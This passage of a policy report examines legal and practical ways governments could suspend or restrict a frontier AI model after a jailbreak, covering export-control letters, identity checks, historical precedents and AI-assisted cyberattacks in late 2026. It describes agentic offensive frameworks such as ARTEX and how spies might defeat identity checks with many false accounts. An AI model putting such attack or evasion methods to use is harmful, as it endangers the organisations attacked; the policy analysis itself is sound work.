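Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users the June order covered. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, which a user can disguise, but not the user's citizenship. A French engineer living in Texas has an American address, bank card and phone number. Relying on internet addresses could also misidentify an American on holiday in Paris as French.

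Documents are better evidence but also have gaps. A passport shows citizenship, but roughly half of Americans don't have a valid one. A driving licence usually doesn't, because foreign residents can get licences too. A developer would also have to recognise the papers of lawful permanent residents. Many people use a model through another company's app, and the developer may not know who they are.

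Even an accurate check could make two million mistakes at this scale. Suppose a model has 200 million users, of whom 60 million are allowed to use it and 140 million are foreign persons who are not. If the check is wrong 1% of the time in each group, it will refuse 600,000 people who should have access and admit 1.4 million who should not. If everyone wrongly refused appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, handling the appeals would take 50 full-time staff a year.

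A stricter check would turn away more Americans. Suppose the developer cut the number of people wrongly admitted to 140,000 by refusing every doubtful case, and this raised the error rate for legitimate users to 5%. It would then refuse three million legitimate users. Given the penalties Lutnick had threatened, Anthropic had good reason not to accept even 140,000 violations.

A spy or criminal would also try more than once, and not at random. If each false identity had an independent 1% chance of passing, trying 100 would give a 63% chance of getting at least one account. Buying or stealing an American's account might be easier still. Identity checks make more sense for a small programme such as Daybreak, where OpenAI can look at each organisation and its plans, than for sorting the whole public by passport.

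### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Governments faced a similar decision about dangerous knowledge in 2011, when two research teams wanted to publish their work on altered forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made forms that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed cases.

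In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to print the main conclusions but remove the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Health officials and researchers who needed the details would get them privately, as in a partners-only release. But nobody had a system for choosing the recipients or sending them the material, and US officials struggled to design one that complied with the law.

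The panel reversed itself in March 2012 after reading revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Its members had learned that the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air did not die of it, although early reports had suggested otherwise. They had also heard more about how the work could help health agencies spot dangerous strains in birds.

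The Dutch government meanwhile insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send the paper to *Science*, an American journal. He called this an attack on scientific freedom, but he applied for the licence and got it in late April. *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court later agreed that the government could require a licence, but in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether it could.

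The panel needed about four months and better evidence to correct its first judgement, and six of its members still disagreed about one of the papers. Officials who have only hours to judge a jailbreak should expect to get some cases wrong, so they should set a date to review each decision. If they want a partners-only release to be a workable option, they also need a list of trusted recipients before an emergency starts.

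The case for caution was stronger with the flu papers than it usually is with a hosted model. Nobody could have taken the details back after publication, so it was reasonable to wait while the panel learned more. A developer can leave a hosted model online while testing a doubtful report and still switch the model off the next day, although the developer can't take back anything an attacker has learned in the meantime.

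## Legal powers to stop a release at once

A government that wants a hosted model offline within hours needs either the developer's agreement or a legal power that works that fast. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued an order under export law, which officials had long applied to chips, machines, software and technical know-how, but not to people typing questions into a model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of that law.

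Whether the law allowed the order depends mostly on whether an American company exports anything when its model, running on a server in the United States, answers a request from someone in France to repair code.

### How an "is informed" letter works

The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, normally restricts a product by publishing a rule, which usually takes months. Its staff draft a definition, consult other departments, often invite comments, and add the product to a public control list.

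An "is informed" letter is much quicker. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular exports, and the requirement applies at once. BIS can give the notice by telephone, as long as it follows up in writing within two working days. The company may apply for a licence, so the letter isn't formally a ban, but it blocks those exports until officials approve an application.

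In August 2022 BIS sent such a letter to the chip maker Nvidia, requiring a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Six weeks later BIS published a general rule on such chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that letters to chip companies often come before public restrictions and usually concern particular buyers. The letter to Anthropic, however, covered every foreign person in the world.

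These letters also get less scrutiny than an ordinary licence application. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, but they don't have to approve a letter. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order at the July hearing, where the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters were increasingly replacing rules that apply equally to everyone, according to S&P Global.

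A company that disagrees with a letter can't safely ignore it and argue later. Each wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If every answer to a foreign user counted as a separate export, Anthropic could have committed millions of violations in a day.

### The two grounds Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. One provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It lists informing a person that a licence is required as one way to do this, which supports the use of a letter.

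But the provision applies to technologies that officials have already identified through a process set out in the same section of the act. Several departments take part in that process, and the public can comment. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology and whether a control would work. In their June letter, the four Members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the required steps and, if not, why it thought it could skip them. Kessler later answered that a letter needs no review by other departments. That doesn't settle the question, because the technology the letter covers may still have to go through the identification process.

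Lutnick's other ground, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), avoids that problem. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using this rule to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

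Export officials might look beyond China and Russia because they worry about diversion, which happens when a buyer in one country passes an item on to someone in another. A trader in a friendly country can resell a chip, and a customer there can share a password even more easily. Axios reported that Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which partly restored Mythos 5, referred to "diversion risks". But the same concern would justify a worldwide licence for almost any online product that a spy could use.

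A narrower rule was available in the same regulations. It restricts the "support", including services, that Americans may give to military-intelligence users in those countries, so it wouldn't matter whether using a model is an export. The rule would have done little about users who hide who they are, though, and it would not have taken the models away from ordinary foreign customers.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

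Suppose a French engineer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to fix some code. The request travels to a server in the United States, the model produces an answer, and the text travels back. The engineer never receives the model's weights, its source code or a description of its design.

Anthropic would have a much harder case if it had sent the weights to Lyon. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) considers weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would hardly affect customers. It would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the weights, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Running a copy of the model in a foreign data centre would also mean sending the weights abroad.

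Export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is called a deemed export. A company that shows a French employee the secret design of a jet engine may need a licence, even if the employee works in Ohio.

The outcome then depends on what counts as a "release". Under BIS's rules, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or when people exchange either in speech or writing. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one either. Someone who asks Fable 5 to repair code seems to be in much the same position as an aircraft passenger,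 who uses the engine without learning how to build it.

The rules on ordinary software also favour Anthropic. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then turn it into object code, which a computer runs. The definition of a deemed export leaves out object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to recover part of the source. A user of Fable 5 does not even receive the object code, because the program stays on Anthropic's server. The exclusion for object code applies only to sharing it with foreigners in the United States, since sending it abroad is still an export.

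For users abroad, Anthropic can rely on three BIS advisory opinions. The 2009 opinion dealt with companies that rent out computing power, the 2011 opinion with foreign staff who run cloud systems, and the 2014 opinion with software that customers use online. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on BIS's website when the firm wrote, and the cloud industry had relied on them for years. BIS can change its interpretation, but it did so in a private letter to one company, which left all the others unsure about their own products.

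Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might use an exemption for published software, because Fable 5 was so widely available. This argument looks weak, because the public could use the model but couldn't obtain a copy of it. If using Fable 5 reveals none of its technology, as Anthropic would want to argue, then Anthropic didn't publish that technology by letting the public use the model.

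### The government's best arguments

A foreign company can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. It sends the model a huge number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, a process called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The government could therefore argue that giving foreign companies access to a model slowly exports the technology.

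This argument is stronger against organised copying than against ordinary customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying a useful ability takes 10 million answers. The engineer in Lyon, asking ten questions a day, would need more than 2,700 years to collect them. A network of 20,000 fake accounts, each asking 100 questions a day, would need five days. Limits on suspicious bulk use would restrict the network without affecting the engineer, but only if Anthropic could recognise the fake accounts as a group.

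Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use other controlled items. The control list includes certain hacking tools and the know-how for developing intrusion software. If a model writes a new exploit for a foreign spy, the spy receives the text, so there is no need to settle whether using the model "releases" it.

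That is probably the government's strongest argument, but it covers only some answers. A translated recipe, for example, contains no hacking know-how. The rules on intrusion software also exclude information that people share to report a vulnerability or respond to a break-in, which is much of what defenders do. Mayer Brown adds that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary", and that Lutnick didn't identify any controlled item that the models would help someone build.

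Officials could justify blocking all answers only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal argument therefore depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's jailbreak.

Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the order. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive and describes a broad suspension as the cautious choice, in which officials stop the deemed export first and examine the technical details later. That is a reasonable way to handle an urgent risk, and export law has always covered intangible technology. But Loveless assumes that using the model is a deemed export, which is the point in dispute.

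Lutnick kept to this view when he relaxed the order. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), his letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for exports of Mythos 5 to approved organisations, "including deemed exports and reexports". The exemption left in place the department's claim that serving these organisations would otherwise require a licence.

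On the public evidence, the government has a plausible case for controlling model weights and a narrower one for controlling answers that contain exploits. Its case for controlling all use of a hosted model by foreigners is much weaker.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports of them. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

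The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The French engineer would probably be covered in Texas as well as in Lyon, because the server is somewhere else in both cases. Officials would still have to show that the model is an item under the department's jurisdiction. They would also have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules, but wouldn't need their approval.

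Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That's a fair inference about what the House believed, but the bill is limited evidence of what existing law means, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and only one chamber has passed this one. In August 2026, PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still showed it with the Senate Banking Committee.

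### Other powers in US law

An emergency declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act must concern a threat that comes largely from abroad, but once it is declared, officials can block many foreign dealings the same day. The Treasury has already used the act to stop Americans from supplying certain cloud services to Russia, so the act covers online services more clearly than export law does.

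Congress added an exception to the act for informational materials, such as books, films and news, so that sanctions would not block the exchange of ideas. In 2020 federal judges relied on it to stop the first Trump administration from restricting the video app TikTok. A model's written answers closely resemble informational material, but an exploit that runs on someone else's computer less clearly qualifies. The president could use the existing emergency declared in 2019 over foreign threats to American communications technology. However, Harvard Law Review points out that the order declaring it was designed for imports from foreign adversaries, not exports to the whole world.

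The Defense Production Act lets the president direct scarce goods to national defence and make companies put government contracts first, even without a declared emergency. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February to secure a supply, which is closer to the act's usual purpose than a shutdown would be. The president can control how companies distribute a product to civilians only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence. Computing power may be scarce, but a shortage was not why Fable 5 was withdrawn. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

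BIS could instead add models to the control list. The Biden administration did this in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule. King & Spalding explain that the rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as no longer existing, while Reddie and Mayer Brown say BIS doesn't enforce it. If the entry is still formally on the control list, officials could revive it quickly, but it would cover only copies of the weights, not access for customers who send prompts to the model.

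The control list also has a holding category, 0Y521, for sensitive items that nobody has classified yet. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that trains AI to analyse satellite and aerial images. The Defense and State departments must agree to each entry, which lasts a year unless BIS extends it. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could use this category to publish technical limits for models. All developers would then know which abilities worried the government, but the limits would have to describe a danger that changes every few months.

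| Power | Speed | Needs a declared emergency? | Reach | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is informed" letter | Same day | No | Named exports by one company | Using a hosted model may not be an export |
| Ordinary control-list entry | Usually months | No | Every company with a listed item | A control on weights doesn't cover users of a hosted model |
| 0Y521 holding category | Probably weeks | No | Every company with the item, for a limited time | Needs a published definition and other departments' agreement |
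| Emergency economic powers | Same day once the president acts | Yes | Foreign dealings, including services | Exception for informational materials |
| Defense Production Act | Days | No | Contracts and supplies of US companies | Made for securing supplies, not stopping sales |

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits all of these powers. Judges are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they speak, and an open-ended licence requirement in a private letter has few of the safeguards they usually expect, such as a deadline and quick access to a court. But courts haven't settled whether a model's answers are protected speech, or whose speech they would be. Users might have a better claim, based on their right to receive information. The government would reply that it is restricting what exploit code does to computers, not the ideas in it. In January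 2025 the Supreme Court accepted a national-security justification for a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, so a free-speech claim might fail.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the June order was filed in Washington by Legion LegalTech. The company says it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (complaint quoted in MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion argues that the order goes beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

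Legion has employees in Canada, according to Mayer Brown. This strengthens its claim that the order itself harmed it, because any of those employees who are foreign persons would have lost access even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

The company still faces serious obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary law that lets courts review what agencies do. Legion therefore has to show that Lutnick broke the Constitution or acted wholly outside his powers, and the Supreme Court warned in 2025 that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds. Legion also relies on the exception for informational materials, but that exception belongs to the emergency powers act, which Lutnick didn't invoke.

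The government can also argue that the court has nothing left to decide, since it lifted the order a week after Legion sued. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas's *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) describes the government making the same argument in a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns, after the State Department stopped controlling their export. Legion could reply that Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the government's no-fly list even though officials had taken him off it, because they hadn't shown that they wouldn't put him back.

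Courts have disagreed about how far to trust the administration when it cites national security against Anthropic. In the California case over Hegseth's blacklisting of the company, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". She wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishment, Axios reported. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's security reasons for keeping Claude out of its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider in October. Both cases concern other laws, but the Washington court's attitude matters more here because it would also hear any appeal by Legion.

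Legion's case was still pending on 30 June, the day the order ended. No ruling, settlement or dismissal has been publicly reported since. If the case ends without a decision, the department will be able to use the same legal theory again without any court having tested it.

### The encryption fight of the 1990s

The US government had a similar dispute over encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended readers can understand them. Until 1996, it controlled exports of strong encryption software as if the software were a weapon. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, while companies and researchers wanted to sell and publish secure software.

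In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had illegally exported it, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book. The government generally let people export printed books, and a reader abroad could scan the pages to recover the program.

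Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995 after the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption method he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the controls before the court could rule. The case eventually ended without a final answer from the higher courts. In a similar case in 1996, a judge in Washington, where Legion later sued, had sided with the government. That case concerned a computer disk containing code that anyone could already export in a book.

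The controls also weakened products that ordinary people used. American companies made browsers with strong encryption for the US market and weaker versions for export, which often used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that a French student found one key in eight days in 1995 using borrowed time on other people's computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many as a 40-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

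In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption too, and online shopping needed it. The old export limits still weakened security in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys designed to comply with those limits.

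Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. One reason, as with PGP, is that nobody could recall the copies. A hosted model avoids that problem, but competition has a similar effect. If customers can get nearly the same ability from a foreign developer, a control on the American product will mostly hurt the American developer and its users.

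The encryption rules are also an argument against Lutnick's reading of the law. The government wrote a special rule to make offering encryption software for download abroad count as an export. It has published no similar rule for hosted models, and even the encryption rule concerns people who obtain a copy of the software.

### What the EU, Britain and China could do

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not have used them in June. It can also evaluate a model and require the developer to reduce risks if the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

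The Commission's procedure is slower than Lutnick's letter. The Commission may first hold a formal dialogue with the developer, which can offer commitments instead, and EU courts can review the decision. The act doesn't require the Commission to act within hours in an emergency. If attackers were already using a jailbreak, the Commission would probably rely on the developer to act voluntarily while officials gathered evidence.

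European governments have their own form of "is informed" letter. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, a national authority can tell an exporter that it needs permission to export an unlisted item if the item may be meant for certain weapons or military uses. Under the regulation, exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. France could try to use this power against a French developer, but it too would have to show that answering a prompt makes the model's technology available.

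Britain has no law specifically for stopping the release of a frontier model. Its export rules, which cover electronic transfers of software and technology, let ministers tell a company that it needs a licence because of a suspected military or weapons use. In an extreme case, ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They would need to show that an emergency threatened serious harm and that existing laws weren't enough. Parliament would have to approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones. No government has used these emergency powers, and using them to deal with one jailbreak would be drastic.

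China's government has broader powers over what its public can use. The rules that make companies register their AI services also let regulators order a domestic service to stop and have a foreign one blocked if it breaks Chinese law. The Export Control Law of 2020 lets officials notify a company that an unlisted item needs a licence because it could endanger national security. They can also change the list of restricted technologies quickly. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app, China added personalised recommendation technology to that list, which gave Beijing a say in the sale.

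These governments could have kept Fable 5 out of their own markets, but none could have switched it off worldwide, because Anthropic and the model's weights were under American jurisdiction. The US government has the same limitation with a model whose developer and servers are in China.

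## Getting defensive tools and fixes out during a wave of attacks

Once attacks are under way, officials may need to get a model, or the fixes it makes possible, to thousands of organisations quickly. Several governments faced this task in the autumn of 2026. Export controls and similar powers have the opposite effect, because they stop people from using a model.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model work through an attack step by step. The model looks for a way in, tries it and, if it fails, uses what it learned to try something else. Security teams originally used these programs for authorised test attacks, but criminals ran them on cheap open models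 or on hosted models accessed through illegal resellers.

According to Martin, the NCSC found that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, but could now find them faster. An attacker could take minutes to find a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attackers' programs are also easy to detect because they create a lot of suspicious traffic, though later ones may be stealthier.

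If that is right, most organisations could have protected themselves in the autumn without Mythos 5, by having someone find and delete old keys, install updates and close unused connections. This may not stay true for long. The November post was mainly about attacks that had already happened, but in early December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

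Japan has the clearest figures. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) counts 166 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in that October period was about five times September's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 1,256 for the previous fiscal year.

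These figures count reports rather than attacks. When someone breaks into a contractor, the contractor and its client may both report it, so one break-in can appear several times. But double counting is unlikely to explain a fivefold jump in a few weeks. The figures are also preliminary and leave out most banks and telecommunications companies. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks, but the commission's table doesn't record how the attackers worked.

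By 12 October, Japan's ruling party was talking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). At the end of the month, the government promised a package of emergency measures.

On 5 December the FBI warned, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), of campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and police. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that a presidential order requires the FBI to call AI "super intelligence". Earlier that week CISA, the US civilian cyber agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks with automated AI tools. The rise is well supported, but its size outside Japan is unclear because neither agency gave a number.

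### What Section 2 of the executive order promised

US officials had been preparing for a wave of attacks like this since June. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 created the government's review of new models, and Section 2, on defence, directed CISA to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools. The text in the Federal Register gives "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" as examples of such operators. The tools could include covered frontier models "where appropriate".

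Section 2 also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. Its staff would coordinate scanning so that several teams didn't search the same program. They would also confirm that reported flaws were real, decide which mattered most, and help distribute the fixes. Officials had 30 days for both jobs.

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was based in the Treasury and already operating. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* added that the clearinghouse's staff had started receiving and ranking reported flaws. But the public could not use it, and McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*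 said it was unclear whether ordinary companies would ever be able to.

Gold Eagle cannot make a company fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how they would protect the data. By September, the law firm Wiley described Gold Eagle in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department.

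Companies have reasons to hold back what they know. The day after Trump signed the order, Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) pointed out that the order didn't protect reports from public-records requests or stop regulators from using them in enforcement. A bank that reports a flaw in its own systems could therefore give its regulator evidence against the bank. According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the clearinghouse's success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share findings.

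Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. The administration has not published how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped fix. It's also not publicly known whether any rural hospital, community bank or utility has received a covered model through Section 2. More has been disclosed about the plans of private programmes, which include OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidies for defenders.

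Section 2 also has a funding gap. It asks budget officials to look for existing grants that could support developers of AI tools that detect flaws, but not for grants that could support repairs.

### From discovery to an installed fix

A flaw goes through five steps before it stops being a danger:

1. **Discovery.** A person or an AI model notices something in a program that looks like a flaw.
2. **Validation.** Someone confirms that it is real and that an attacker could reach it.
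3. **Report.** The finder privately tells the people who maintain the program how to reproduce it.
4. **Patch.** The maintainers change the code, test that the change doesn't break anything else, and publish an update.
5. **Installation.** Everyone who runs the program installs the update.

AI has sped up the discovery of security flaws far more than the later steps. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. In it, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that maintainers had received, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%, though some reports may have been recent and some fixes may be missing from the ledger.

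A rich company can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits AI language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, October 2026). Much of the remaining delay for its products is in installation. A hospital, for example, has to check that an update won't stop its scanners or patient records from working.

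Delays in installing fixes can cause serious harm. Microsoft published a fix for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, a malicious program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's NHS trusts. By then, defenders didn't need a better tool for finding flaws, because the fix was already available.

To speed up patching, CISA now requires federal agencies to sort flaws by urgency and install some fixes in less than three days, according to The Record's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm about AI’s threat to cybersecurity*. Many small utilities don't have the staff to meet such a deadline.

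Sorting flaws by urgency could save a lot of work. Organisations around the world had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of them (Clubic, November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*), or roughly 1,400. That percentage has stayed about the same, so the number of exploited flaws has probably doubled too.

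Nobody knows in advance which 1.4% attackers will choose. The FBI warns against simply fixing flaws in order of severity, because AI-assisted attackers quickly combine several minor mistakes to take control of a system. It wants organisations to close the gaps that lead directly to their most important systems and data. Many of those gaps, such as a password that never expires, aren't software flaws, so no maintainer can publish a patch for them and a clearinghouse for software flaws may never hear of them.

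### When finding more flaws means fixing fewer

An example with invented numbers shows what happens to a maintenance team when more people get the tool. Suppose the team has ten people who each work 40 hours a week on security. Checking a report takes one hour, and repairing a flaw takes five. All the reports describe real, separate flaws, and the team starts with no backlog.

With 100 reports a week, the team spends 100 hours checking and has 300 left, enough for 60 repairs. If twice as many outsiders get the tool and send 200 reports, checking takes 200 hours and leaves time for only 40 repairs.

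| Situation | Reports per week | Repairs per week | Waiting after 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten staff, original access | 100 | 60 | 1,040 |
| Ten staff, twice the access | 200 | 40 | 4,160 |
| Ten staff, twice the access, someone else checks the reports | 200 | 80 | 3,120 |
| Twenty staff, twice the access | 200 | 120 | 2,080 |

Doubling access while the team stays the same size cuts repairs by a third and quadruples the backlog. If the team doubles too, the backlog is still twice its original length.

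The flaws were there before anyone reported them, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean that the software is more dangerous. It matters more which flaws the team repairs. Suppose attackers would use one in ten of the reported flaws, so the number of dangerous ones reported rises from 10 to 20 a week. If the team can recognise them, it can repair all 20 with time to spare, and wider access has doubled the number of dangerous flaws it repairs. If it can't and picks flaws at random, it will repair about four dangerous ones a week, down from six.

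A clearinghouse is a good idea, provided its staff check and sort the reports of software flaws. Merging duplicates and confirming the rest gives maintainers more time for repairs, but only passing reports on may make the queue longer. *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that, at the launch, analysts were asking whether the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, could get flaws fixed, not whether it could find more.

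AI can write repairs as well as reports, which might solve much of the problem. But CSIS mentions experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of cases. If one in ten repairs introduced a flaw, a team making 120 repairs a week would add 12 new flaws a week. People would still have to review the repairs, and they could become the new bottleneck. At the moment, paying for maintainers' time would probably do more good than providing access to a new model.

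### Fixes that reveal the flaw

When a maintainer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old one to find the flaw. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks. Geller reports that AI can now help produce an exploit within minutes. An agency that takes three days to install a fix might be exposed to a working exploit for nearly all of that time.

Fixing a flaw in public can reveal it before the planned announcement. In 2017 researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the processors of most computers. Intel and other companies spent about six months preparing fixes and planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. But programmers were changing the Linux kernel in public, and outsiders guessed what the changes were for. The companies had to announce the flaws six days early, before some of the fixes were ready.

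Holding back a patch is rarely a good idea, because attackers may already know about the flaw. Geller cites an estimate from the security firm Mandiant that patches came out an average of seven days after the first exploits. In those cases, even installing the patch immediately would not prevent the first attacks. Maintainers can still limit the damage by preparing updates for every affected version before publishing any, and by giving users a temporary workaround, such as switching off the vulnerable feature.

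An organisation that has no patch yet also needs to contain attacks quickly. The FBI recommends automatically cancelling stolen credentials and isolating affected machines, then having staff review those actions. Cancelling a password is easy to undo, but isolating a hospital's records system could delay treatment, the kind of mistake Chismon warned about. A hospital could reasonably automate the steps that are easy to undo and leave the others to someone on call.

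### The risk of arming attackers

Giving out a defensive tool is riskier than publishing a fix, because the tool can help an attacker find other flaws. ARTEX, one of the main programs used in the autumn attacks, began as an openly published tool for testing security. It came out in July, and the FBI has traced malicious use back to at least August, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). GitHub no longer offered it after 8 October, but a search of internet data up to late November found thousands of ARTEX control pages that had first appeared after that date, including some that belonged to researchers and defenders.

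ARTEX went to everyone at once, unlike a hosted model for vetted organisations, but it still shows how soon misuse can follow release. If criminals need only a few weeks, officials can't count on defenders having months to use a widely available tool before anyone abuses it.

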